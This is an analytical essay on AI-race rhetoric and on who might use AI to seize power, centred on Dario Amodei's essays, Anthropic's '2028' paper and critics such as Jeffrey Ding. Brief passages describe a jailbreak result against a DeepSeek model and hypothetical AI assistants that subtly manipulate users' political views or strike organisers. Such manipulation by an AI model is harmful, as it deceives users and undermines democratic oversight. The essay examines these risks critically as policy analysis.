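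Transformer quotes Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, as saying "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". His chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Wall Street analysts on a call in February 2025 that "we are at war with China". Povolny (2025) argued in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* that profit was the real motive for such talk. Sankar's audience gives this some support, because analysts value Palantir's shares and a country at war buys more from defence contractors. But he may still have been sincere, since people who believe that a war is coming may well choose to work for a company that supplies the army.

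Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a longer and more careful case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the CCP to recognise the importance of human-level AI, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of compute and energy. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now manages more than $1.5 billion, Transformer reported. He would profit if investors and governments acted on his forecast. But he went further than the defence executives in questioning corporate power. He expected the US government to take over the development of superintelligence and did not think it should leave that to a start-up.

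Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, accepts that the United States is competing with China but opposes export controls. The company has called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that Chinese developers who run their systems on American chips will have less incentive to develop their own chips. Supporters of controls reply that China would use the American chips to catch up in the meantime. Who is right depends largely on how soon Chinese companies could make good enough chips without help. Both sides include companies with a commercial interest, since Nvidia would earn more by selling to China and Anthropic would face weaker competitors if those sales were blocked.

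Axios reported in August 2026 that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had joined Mark Zuckerberg in warning about a small group of gatekeepers. Both men favour open models, which anyone can download and run. Such models would weaken the hold of OpenAI and Anthropic, but people would still need chips to run them. The warning does not cover Nvidia's own position as the main supplier of those chips.

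| Speaker | Named danger | Requested policy | Speaker's own power named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2024 | Authoritarian states leading in AI | Security, infrastructure, clear export rules, global norms | No |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | The CCP; governments amassing power; burdensome laws | Relief from state laws, fair use, chip controls, data centres, federal adoption | No |
| Altman, 2026 | Loss of control; a few companies holding power | Wide access, frontier testing, pacing tools in government hands | Yes, with few limits beyond safety |
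| Wang, Scale AI | China winning an "AI war" | A five-point plan to win; more Pentagon spending on AI | Not in these statements |
| Karp and Sankar, Palantir | China and Russia owning AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | Not in these statements |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The CCP reaching superintelligence first | A trillion-dollar expansion; a government-led project | AI companies' power, but not his own as an investor |
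| Nvidia | America losing its technological lead; a few gatekeepers | Wide chip sales and open models | Not in these statements |

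## Where does Anthropic's chief executive place AI companies among the dangers?

Dario Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among the actors he fears might use AI to seize power, after the CCP, democracies with competitive AI, and non-democratic countries with large data centres. He published this list in January 2026, three months before Altman warned about a handful of companies. The list is hard to reconcile with the charge that developers talk about China to avoid talking about themselves, which fits Amodei's earlier essays better. In 2024 and early 2025, he described how democracies should win the lead in AI but wrote almost nothing about what the companies holding that lead might do with it. His remedies are still uneven, because legislators could vote now on his proposals for China, while most of his proposals on companies' political power are advice to the companies.

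### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is mostly a hopeful essay about medicine, mental health and poverty. But he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and said it would probably improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on. In response, he proposed an "entente strategy", a term from the title of a forthcoming paper by the research institute RAND.

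Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It uses its lead to build military superiority, and offers a share of AI's benefits to any country that supports its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei called these the stick and the carrot. As more countries accept the offer, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the contest than facing a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped that a temporary lead could become a durable one. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

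Companies would build the models behind both the stick and the carrot, and Amodei wrote that the plan would require them to cooperate closely with democratic governments. He did not consider how that partnership might go wrong, for example if a company used its position to extract favours from the government, or if the government turned the company's models on its own citizens. His introduction did call it dangerous to view companies as "unilaterally shaping the world", but he was explaining there why Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits, and criticising executives who talk like prophets.

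In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, replied that the strategy would harm American national security regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He also reported that other people privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". Amodei presents it as a bargain that everyone can eventually accept, but the Chinese government would notice that the other side sets the terms and has the better weapons. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, objected to his view of international relations, in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. That describes his 2024 essay fairly but his January 2026 essay poorly, since in the later essay he ranks democratic governments as the second-greatest danger.

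Three months later, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek led many people to ask whether export controls had failed. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) argued that they had become even more important. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and expected building it to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would certainly have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared China would put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. If China could not get them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while. The United States and its allies might then use recursive self-improvement to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

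Amodei moves from companies to countries without comment. At the start of his argument American companies own the chips, and by the end "the US and its allies" hold the lead. In practice the companies would hold it, and the government would have as much of it as it could buy or command. He also wrote that he did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries and that he objected to the authoritarian government they answer to. He did not ask whom the researchers at American companies answer to. That omission isn't very surprising in a short essay about chips written within days of a market panic, but the question matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to prefer his unipolar world. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* would choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one if forced to, but does not accept that those are the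 only choices.

### The ranking of January 2026

Amodei addressed the question a year later in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to think about it as a national security adviser would. One of the five dangers he listed was that whoever controlled this country, perhaps a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor", would use it to dominate everyone else. He expected this danger to come mainly from large, established actors, because seizing power requires overcoming everybody else, while a terrorist group can cause a catastrophe without being strong.

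Amodei then described four tools for seizing power: swarms of autonomous armed drones, surveillance that can read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications, propaganda from an AI agent that has known its target for years, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". To decide who might misuse them, he considered which actors have the most access to AI, which start with the most political power, and which have a history of repression. He listed these actors in order of severity.

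1. The CCP comes first because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. It is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and it already uses AI surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs. Amodei thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims.
2. Democracies with competitive AI come second. Amodei wants them to have AI weapons and intelligence tools, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. But these tools need very few operators, so a government could get around the safeguards that normally stop its army and intelligence services from turning on the population. Some of those safeguards are already eroding. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it.
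3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres come third. Most of them cannot develop frontier models, but a government could seize a data centre on its territory and run existing models there for its own ends.
4. AI companies come last. They control data centres, train the best models and know most about using them, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Much of what a company would have to do to build an AI autocracy would therefore be illegal, or at least look very suspicious.

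Amodei made one exception to that last point. He thought a company could use its products to "brainwash" its customers, and said the public should be alert to this. He admitted it was awkward for the head of an AI company to write such things, and called for a lot of scrutiny of how AI companies are run.

Amodei returns to company power in a later chapter on the economy, outside the ranking. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of American GDP in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. By Amodei's estimate, the same share today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk already has about $700 billion. Amodei could imagine AI companies, chip-makers and related businesses earning $3 trillion a year, with personal fortunes in the trillions. A few very rich people might then control government policy through their influence, while everyone else lost the leverage they get from being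 needed in the economy.

Amodei thought AI companies might already have begun to gain power through the state. Spending on data centres accounts for a substantial part of American growth, which ties the government's political interests to the companies' financial ones. As evidence, he cited technology companies' reluctance to criticise the government and the government's "extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI". A company that gains power this way works through an existing state, so it doesn't need to build a police state of its own. Amodei ranked companies by what they could do alone, and might have placed them higher if he had included this chapter's argument.

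### Five defences

Amodei proposed five defences. The first is to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and data centres to the CCP, which he called perhaps the single most important action available. He compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. The second is to give AI to the military and intelligence services of democracies so that they can resist autocracies and, with a large enough lead, contain them.

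His third defence is a hard line against abuse within democracies. He argued that a democracy should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make it more like its autocratic adversaries. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely. Autonomous weapons and strategic AI have legitimate uses, so he asked for great caution with them instead, and worried most about having too few "fingers on the button". He also saw a gap in the law, because the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in a public place. In the past nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but an AI system could use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei said he would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

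The fourth defence would extend those limits abroad through an international taboo, with the worst uses of AI perhaps treated as crimes against humanity. The fifth is to watch AI companies and their connection to the government carefully. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent things like fraud, could cope with powerful AI. He suggested that there "may also be value" in companies publicly promising not to do certain things, such as stockpiling military hardware, letting one person use large amounts of compute without accountability, or using their products as propaganda.

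The consequences of ignoring these defences differ greatly. Officials can refuse an exporter a licence to ship banned chips to China, and prosecutors can bring charges if it ships them anyway. A court could stop an agency from recording every street conversation, but only after Congress had passed the kind of law Amodei says he would support. A company that breaks a public promise suffers some embarrassment if someone finds out.

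The promise about compute addresses a real danger, since a chief executive with private use of thousands of AI agents could investigate rivals or plan a takeover without involving any employees who might object. But outsiders cannot see who is using a company's compute. To be enforceable, the promise would need three things that Amodei did not propose: logs that the chief executive could not edit, an outside auditor to inspect them, and a penalty if the auditor found a breach.

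In Amodei's defence, the United States had been restricting chip exports for more than three years, while no country had much experience of preventing an AI company from seizing power. He also argued that rules written before a danger is well understood often backfire, so governments should start with limited ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* called this gradual approach "dangerously naive" for someone who thought powerful AI might be only a year or two away. That criticism was about the risk of humans losing control of AI, for which Amodei wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their safety work. It applies more strongly to the risk of companies seizing political power, for which he did not propose even a disclosure law.

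He was firmer about wealth, supporting progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies. He also said that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Heavy taxes would leave the owners with less money to spend on politics, but the company would still control its models.

Anthropic also sells what the second defence calls for. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* noted that the company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and that its AI model, Claude, ran on classified networks through partners such as Palantir. The Decoder did not think this fundamentally contradicted Amodei's red lines, and Anthropic has since defended one of them against the Pentagon by refusing to build software for mass surveillance. The Pentagon gave an anonymous assurance that it would follow the law, but this did not satisfy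 Platformer, a technology newsletter, which pointed out that other parts of the government were already doing what Amodei had warned about. In that dispute a company acted as a check on a government, a possibility that a list of dangers would naturally leave out.

### The February interview and the May paper

In a February 2026 interview, the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath asked Amodei whether someone who had once planned to be a professor was the best person for such an important role. Amodei replied that there was "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading these companies, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *The AI Tsunami Is Here* (2026). He said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power, which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident".

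One of the two safeguards he offered was Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and appoint most of its board. This arrangement gives Anthropic a way to restrain or replace a chief executive who abuses his position, which is more than most companies have. But Anthropic designed the trust, the public has no say in who serves on it, and it has no authority over other developers.

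The other safeguard was regulation. Kamath suggested that new rules would make life harder for newcomers and so entrench the leading firms. Amodei answered that California's SB 53 spares smaller companies and applies only to Anthropic and three or four others. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to handicap start-ups, but it doesn't show how the law would stop one of those few large companies from gaining political power, since the law mainly requires them to publish safety information.

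Anthropic's May policy paper never names company power as a danger. It refers readers to Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* for the likely effects of AI. Amodei argues that rulers depend on people, and he used a version of this argument to explain why democracies came second on his list of dangers, but Anthropic applies the argument only to authoritarian rule.

Anthropic worries that a close race would make American companies careless about safety. A longer American lead might correct that, but it would do nothing about a company that wanted power for itself.

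Amodei ranked the dangers in a long personal essay, while Anthropic used its paper to ask legislators and officials for specific measures. An official who read only the paper would not have learned that Amodei considered companies like his own a threat.

### What changed in June 2026

Amodei did not rank the dangers in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He warned of a surprise seizure of power by "a range of dangerous actors", then discussed governments at some length and companies more briefly. In discussing companies, he drew a comparison with the East India Company and mentioned the Gilded Age.

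The comparison with the East India Company undermines Amodei's reason for putting companies fourth. In January he had said that they lacked a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but the East India Company began as a trading business and acquired both. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it later ruled much of India with its own army until the British Crown took over in 1858. Amodei now worried that AI would soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and wanted checks and balances on both. He did not withdraw the ranking, but he no longer described companies as a lesser tier of risk.

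His proposals for governments became more specific. Besides the ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and the end of bulk data purchases, he wanted autonomous weapons to obey courts and legislatures. For example, a judge or legal review panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out legitimate oversight. He also proposed giving anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Otherwise, a small business fighting a fine might have only an ordinary chatbot while the agency had a system that could outargue any lawyer.

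In the same essay, Amodei again proposed a coalition of democracies, but with stricter conditions. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, and help defend one another. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposed for the United States. In 2024 he had asked partner countries only to support the coalition's strategy for promoting democracy. A government that joined on the new terms could not easily use the threat from China to excuse spying on its own people. Amodei did not spell out a similar condition for companies, so a country might qualify even if a single AI company dominated its politics.

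He had also lowered his ambitions for what the coalition would do with its lead, moving a long way from an "eternal 1991." In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he wanted democracies to have the stronger hand when countries negotiated the rules for a world with powerful AI. He said the leading side should not simply announce that it was in charge, and that taking complete control would be wrong anyway.

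The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for the AI age* describes Cold War logic in the plan for allies to wall themselves off from autocracies, but also points out that the essay presents the state as both a protector and a possible instrument of tyranny. Amodei is less specific about companies than about autocracies or the state, since he offers little to check companies' political power beyond Anthropic's trust as a model for the industry.

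### Is fourth place too low?

Amodei's three criteria conflict when applied to companies. Companies have more access to frontier AI than anyone else, including the US government, which has to get the models from them. But they have less political power than a state, and no record of repression comparable to the CCP's. Their rank therefore depends on how much each criterion counts, which Amodei did not say. He must have given a lot of weight to being a state, because he ranked the companies that create frontier models below countries that can only run them. Those countries often have large data centres only because companies from democracies built them there, as OpenAI is doing in Abu Dhabi.

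The ranking also depends on how likely an AI company is to misuse a commanding lead in AI, which nobody can measure. Suppose, using invented figures, that the CCP has a 10% chance of gaining such a lead and a 60% chance of then using it to dominate others, for an overall risk of 6%. Suppose also that some American company has a 70% chance of gaining the lead but only a 5% chance of misusing it in the same way, for a risk of 3.5%. The CCP is then the greater danger. If the company's chance of misusing the lead is 10% instead, its risk rises to 7% and it becomes the greater danger. A small change in how far one trusts the companies can therefore reverse the ranking.

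Amodei's best reply is that the evidence about the CCP is much stronger. The CCP has already used AI to repress people, whereas a company seizing power is still hypothetical. It makes sense to worry more about an actor that has done something similar before. A company with the best model would also still need people to guard buildings and make arrests, and its staff could leak its plans to a newspaper.

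This reply is strong now but will weaken as AI improves. The companies' clean record is weak evidence, because none of them has yet had the opportunity to seize a country. They are also coming to depend less on their staff as AI takes over more of the work, which is the same reason Amodei fears for the citizens of autocracies. He wrote in January that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code. As this continues, fewer employees will be in a position to notice a plot or refuse to take part in it.

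His argument from legitimacy works well for some kinds of abuse. A company that built a drone army would be breaking the law openly, and the police or the real army would stop it. Influence over users is much harder to see. A company could adjust its chatbot to dwell a little longer on the costs whenever someone asks about a bill to regulate AI. Each answer could be accurate, and no single user could detect the pattern. It isn't clear that the company would have broken any law.

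To show how well a model can come to know someone, Amodei told Kamath about a co-founder who gave Claude a diary of his thoughts and fears and asked for comments. Claude suggested other fears that he had not written down, and was mostly right. Amodei said that a model that knows someone this well could help them or manipulate them "on behalf of some agenda". Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots, and a company does not need a state's legitimacy to influence how they vote.

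A defender of the ranking can answer that a democratic government can give a company orders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. No outside authority can give the CCP an order like that. This is probably the best argument for ranking AI companies fourth, and it is persuasive as long as the government and the company remain separate and the government is willing to act.

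But the department cited only undefined national security concerns, so the order also shows why Amodei ranked democratic governments second. Companies and governments can work together, too. The Council on Foreign Relations also cited reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying for the United States, to work on offensive cyber operations. Such a company can use some of the government's legitimacy and infrastructure, which Amodei says companies lack, and the government gets expertise that it could not easily develop itself. Ranking companies fourth is reasonable if they act alone, but the ranking leaves out the danger of a company and a government acting together.

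## How strong is the case that an autocratic lead would be the worst outcome?

The case is strong on repression inside China and much weaker on conquest abroad. Economists have found that facial recognition helps the Chinese government suppress protest. By independent estimates, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces only a few percent as much computing power as its American competitor Nvidia. But the claims that a lead in AI would last, and that it would allow one country to dominate the others, are still conjecture. Even a lasting autocratic lead might not be the worst outcome, since people could lose control of AI altogether.

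### How AI could make an autocracy permanent

Amodei fears four tools (surveillance, propaganda, autonomous weapons and strategic advice). Together they would reduce a ruler's need for willing soldiers, police and officials, and each would make the others more effective.

Suppose dockworkers in a port city start talking privately about a strike. A surveillance system reads their messages and identifies the eight people the others listen to. All eight use an AI assistant every day, and it starts repeatedly bringing up how a strike could hurt their families. Two of them carry on anyway, so drones follow them everywhere. A strategic adviser picks the method for each person and learns from the results. An autocracy can break a strike today, but it needs informers, censors and police officers to cooperate, and some of them will have cousins at the port.

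Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would protect other countries from such a state. Powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect a launch. Or a government might take over another country with surveillance and propaganda alone, without there ever being a clear moment for a nuclear response. He admits that these things may not be feasible. Finding submarines, for example, takes sensors in the ocean as well as intelligence, and an attacker would want to be nearly certain of finding every submarine.

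Defenders could also build drones to fight drones, and use AI to repair their software before anyone attacks it. Amodei replies that this works only if the defenders' AI is comparably powerful, and that recursive self-improvement might put the leader too far ahead for them to match. In September 2026, he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer.

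It is less clear that the leader would keep pulling away. *Why America Wins*, an older forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, gives reasons on both sides. Companies constantly learn one another's methods by hiring researchers and studying published models, so a follower does not have to rediscover everything. Compute also limits how many ideas a developer can test. In the group's model, a thousandfold increase in top research talent makes progress only 25 times faster. But at that speed, a one-month lead would equal about two years of progress at the old pace.

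A balance of power would not help people who already live under an autocracy. Amodei warns that several AI powers could hold one another off while each repressed its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An American lead would therefore not by itself free anyone in China. Amodei hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, partly by using intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also suggests that people may be unable to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution.

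Democracies have an advantage because courts, elections and newspapers can correct a government that misuses AI. Those checks can fail, but the CCP faces far fewer of them. This supports the claim that an autocracy would use AI worse than a democracy would, but it doesn't show how well a democracy would use it.

### What AI already does for the Chinese state

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other in China. They combined data on AI companies, government contracts and social unrest since the early 2010s. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. After local unrest, the authorities bought more facial-recognition AI, and these purchases reduced later unrest. MIT News reported that the wider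 use of AI also increased the country's capacity for innovation.

This study is good evidence for the second premise of the rival-state argument, that an autocracy would use AI badly, and it comes from academic economists rather than a company that sells AI. It also gives some support to the third premise, that an autocracy might take the lead, because state demand seems to help Chinese AI companies. But facial recognition only identifies protesters, and someone still has to arrest them. The study shows that AI made the ruler's enforcers more effective, but it doesn't test Amodei's larger fear that AI will make them unnecessary.

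Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, is the usual example of how far such a system can go. Anthropic says state security agencies there combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications, and argues that people alone could not have achieved repression on that scale. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the authorities in Xinjiang had committed serious human rights violations. Anthropic expects frontier AI to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive. That seems likely, because software could do much of the listening and reading that staff do now.

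Anthropic also says that China's exports of these tools have helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is sceptical about the extent of this effect. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese-style internet infrastructure increases repression by governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism. The two positions are compatible, because the exports may help existing dictators find dissidents without making democracies authoritarian. If so, the exports are a serious problem for people who live under dictators, but are unlikely to lead to the worldwide system of control that Andreessen feared.

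### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

Anthropic published its paper *2028* on 14 May 2026, while Donald Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating export controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reported. The paper divides the competition into four fronts:

1. **Intelligence:** who builds the most capable models.
2. **Domestic adoption:** who puts AI to use most effectively in business and government.
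3. **Global distribution:** whose chips and models the world economy runs on.
4. **Resilience:** who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy.

Anthropic considers intelligence most important, but warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply. It barely discusses resilience.

In the first future, American policymakers have closed the gaps in the export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. When an American laboratory makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the delay to secure their software and agree on rules. Other countries want to join the side with the better technology, and Chinese AI companies compete only in a small group of autocracies.

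In the second future, the gaps have stayed open and the controls have loosened. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses AI in its economy and armed forces more effectively than the United States does. Its military hackers gain access to important infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, which gives the CCP influence over the economies that depend on them.

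Even in this bad future, the United States still has the better models. Anthropic warns in the introduction that Chinese companies might overtake America, but in the scenario China only nearly matches American models while adopting AI faster. The paper therefore argues against letting China get close, and it does not describe what an autocracy with a clear lead would do.

An earlier Anthropic policy document made a stronger claim, predicting that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic's *2028* instead describes an ongoing contest. That claim is easier to defend, but it also makes falling behind seem less permanent.

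### From chips to months of lead

The figures on chip production are the best supported part of the paper. Anthropic expects Huawei to produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire reached the same figures by assuming that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than public estimates suggested. When he assumed half as many, the figures were under 3% for 2026 and 1% for 2027.

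Epoch AI, a research group, made a separate estimate based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component that Huawei struggles to obtain. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's share again comes to less than 4%.

But Chinese developers do not rely on Huawei alone. In January 2026, the US government began to allow case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a think tank report, estimated that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. That many would provide about four times as much computing power as all the chips China could make that year.

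Anthropic also cites a study estimating that America would have roughly 11 times more compute than China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightens export controls. IFP calculated an American advantage of 21 to 49 times in chips made during 2026, assuming China received no exports and smuggled nothing. The range comes from two ways of measuring the performance of Nvidia's newer chips. Both estimates depend on a stricter policy than the one the United States adopted in January.

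Converting such ratios into months is much harder. AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had five times China's compute but forecast a lead of only three to six months. Rival companies split America's chips, while China might pool most of its chips in one national project, so the leading projects could be closer in compute than the national totals suggest. Anthropic writes only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible", which is best read as a hope about what stricter policy could achieve.

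### Would a large lead make safety talks easier?

Anthropic claims that a comfortable lead would help both safety work at home and talks with China, and it supports this with some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that when testers used a common trick to get past safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

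The economics blog Noahpinion agrees that China would be more likely to cooperate if the United States were comfortably ahead, because of the CCP's appetite for power. Ding replies in ChinAI that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if governments later wanted to use monitoring built into chips to verify an agreement. He also doubts that a close contest is always more dangerous, citing a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which additional competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability but can reduce it at higher ones.

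Nuclear history offers little support for Anthropic's claim that a lead would help in talks with rivals. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. One precedent cannot settle the matter, but this one makes the claim look more like a guess than a conclusion drawn from experience.

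### Ding's charge of dogma

Ding replied to Anthropic's paper about two weeks after it appeared. He listed seven assumptions that he thought the company held on faith, and compared its sense that time to act was running out to evangelical warnings that the end times are near. The charge of dogma fits the paper better than it fits Amodei's essays. Amodei wrote in January that nothing in *The Adolescence of Technology* was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

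Ding complains that Amodei forecast transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 and that the date has now slipped to 2028. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is consistent with the earlier forecast. Ding's joke that human-level AI is always two years away is also less convincing now, given the acceleration Amodei described in September.

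Ding's case is stronger when he questions how fast armies and economies can absorb AI. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, including electricity, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and mattered more for communications, transport and logistics than for spectacular weapons. He expects AI to require reorganisation, as electricity did. Even a three-engineer team at OpenAI that built a product entirely from AI-written code spent its Fridays for a while cleaning up the AI's poor work.

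In a comment on the article, a reader objected that Ding had not taken seriously the chance of massive improvement in a short time. How quickly such an improvement would have effects probably depends on how the AI is used. In cybersecurity, a new ability can have effects within weeks. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with its Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. But a drone fleet needs factories, spare parts and trained crews, which a new model does not supply.

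Ding also doubts that China would be better at using AI if the two countries had equally good models, as Anthropic's second future requires. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, and he has found that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology and staff between industry and the military. He also does not think the world is dividing into separate American and Chinese systems, since the American company Perplexity already offers subscribers a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

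Anthropic warned that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the CCP would have had first access to a system that can find and exploit software flaws. Ding concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might have this effect, although it is unclear whom they cover.

The dispute about timing affects the case for export controls. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, the controls may mainly encourage China to build its own advanced chip industry before the contest is decided. AI Futures Project expected the crucial period to come in 2027 or 2028, but agreed that China would be in a strong position if it came in the 2030s. The argument's urgency therefore depends heavily on a forecast about AI progress, and someone can doubt that forecast while believing everything Anthropic says about the CCP.

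### A lead in what?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he finds Amodei vague about what China would be leading in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has better robots and more AI in its factories. Bauschard asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will last beyond the next model release. He points out that AI-driven drones require minerals, energy, engineers and supply lines, so a better model is not enough for military dominance.

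Anthropic partly specifies what the lead is in with its four fronts. It has supplied evidence for both sides on how a lead becomes military power. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base was more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. China had also added over 400 gigawatts of electricity generation in 2024, more than ten times what America added. Chhabra concluded that China might be far better placed to exploit powerful AI for military mobilisation.

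If he is right, a Chinese lead in models would be more dangerous than an American lead of the same size, because China could build more with it. That strengthens the case for keeping China behind, but it also means an American lead of a year or two might produce much less military power than Anthropic hopes.

Cyberattacks are the most plausible way for a country to turn a better AI model quickly into power over another country, because they don't require factories. Noahpinion imagines a China so far ahead that it can hack into American banks and erase people's wealth, while its own AI blocks any attempt to hack back. The United States would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over such an attack. Bauschard agrees that such a gap would be a serious strategic advantage.

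The United States could still respond in other ways, such as sanctions or conventional strikes on data centres. The scenario also requires AI to help attackers more than defenders, which Ding doubts. He notes that Mythos found many of the systems at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to be relatively well protected already. Nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, so even this route to dominance is conjecture.

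### Could an American lead provoke an attack?

Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might act if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI. They could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI effort before the American advantage became durable. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* argues that any case for racing must account for how rivals will react, possibly with a pre-emptive strike. A bet that looks worthwhile in isolation can have a negative expected value once those reactions are included.

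Export controls might provoke China well before anyone gains a decisive lead. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a cornered China seeking leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames winner-takes-all thinking in Washington for a similar danger. A war over Taiwan could also destroy the chip supply that the American lead depends on, since the Taiwanese company TSMC has almost 90% of the world's capacity to make leading-edge chips, by IFP's figures.

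Anthropic expects the opposite effect, describing an overwhelming American advantage as a powerful deterrent to aggression. That may be true once the advantage exists, but the danger of pre-emption comes earlier, while China can still hope to stop the US from gaining it. Some of Amodei's other ideas would make this period more tense. He writes that autocracy may have no place in the age of AI, and that democracies should use their intelligence services to degrade autocracies from within. Chinese leaders who read this could reasonably conclude that the coalition's lead threatens their survival.

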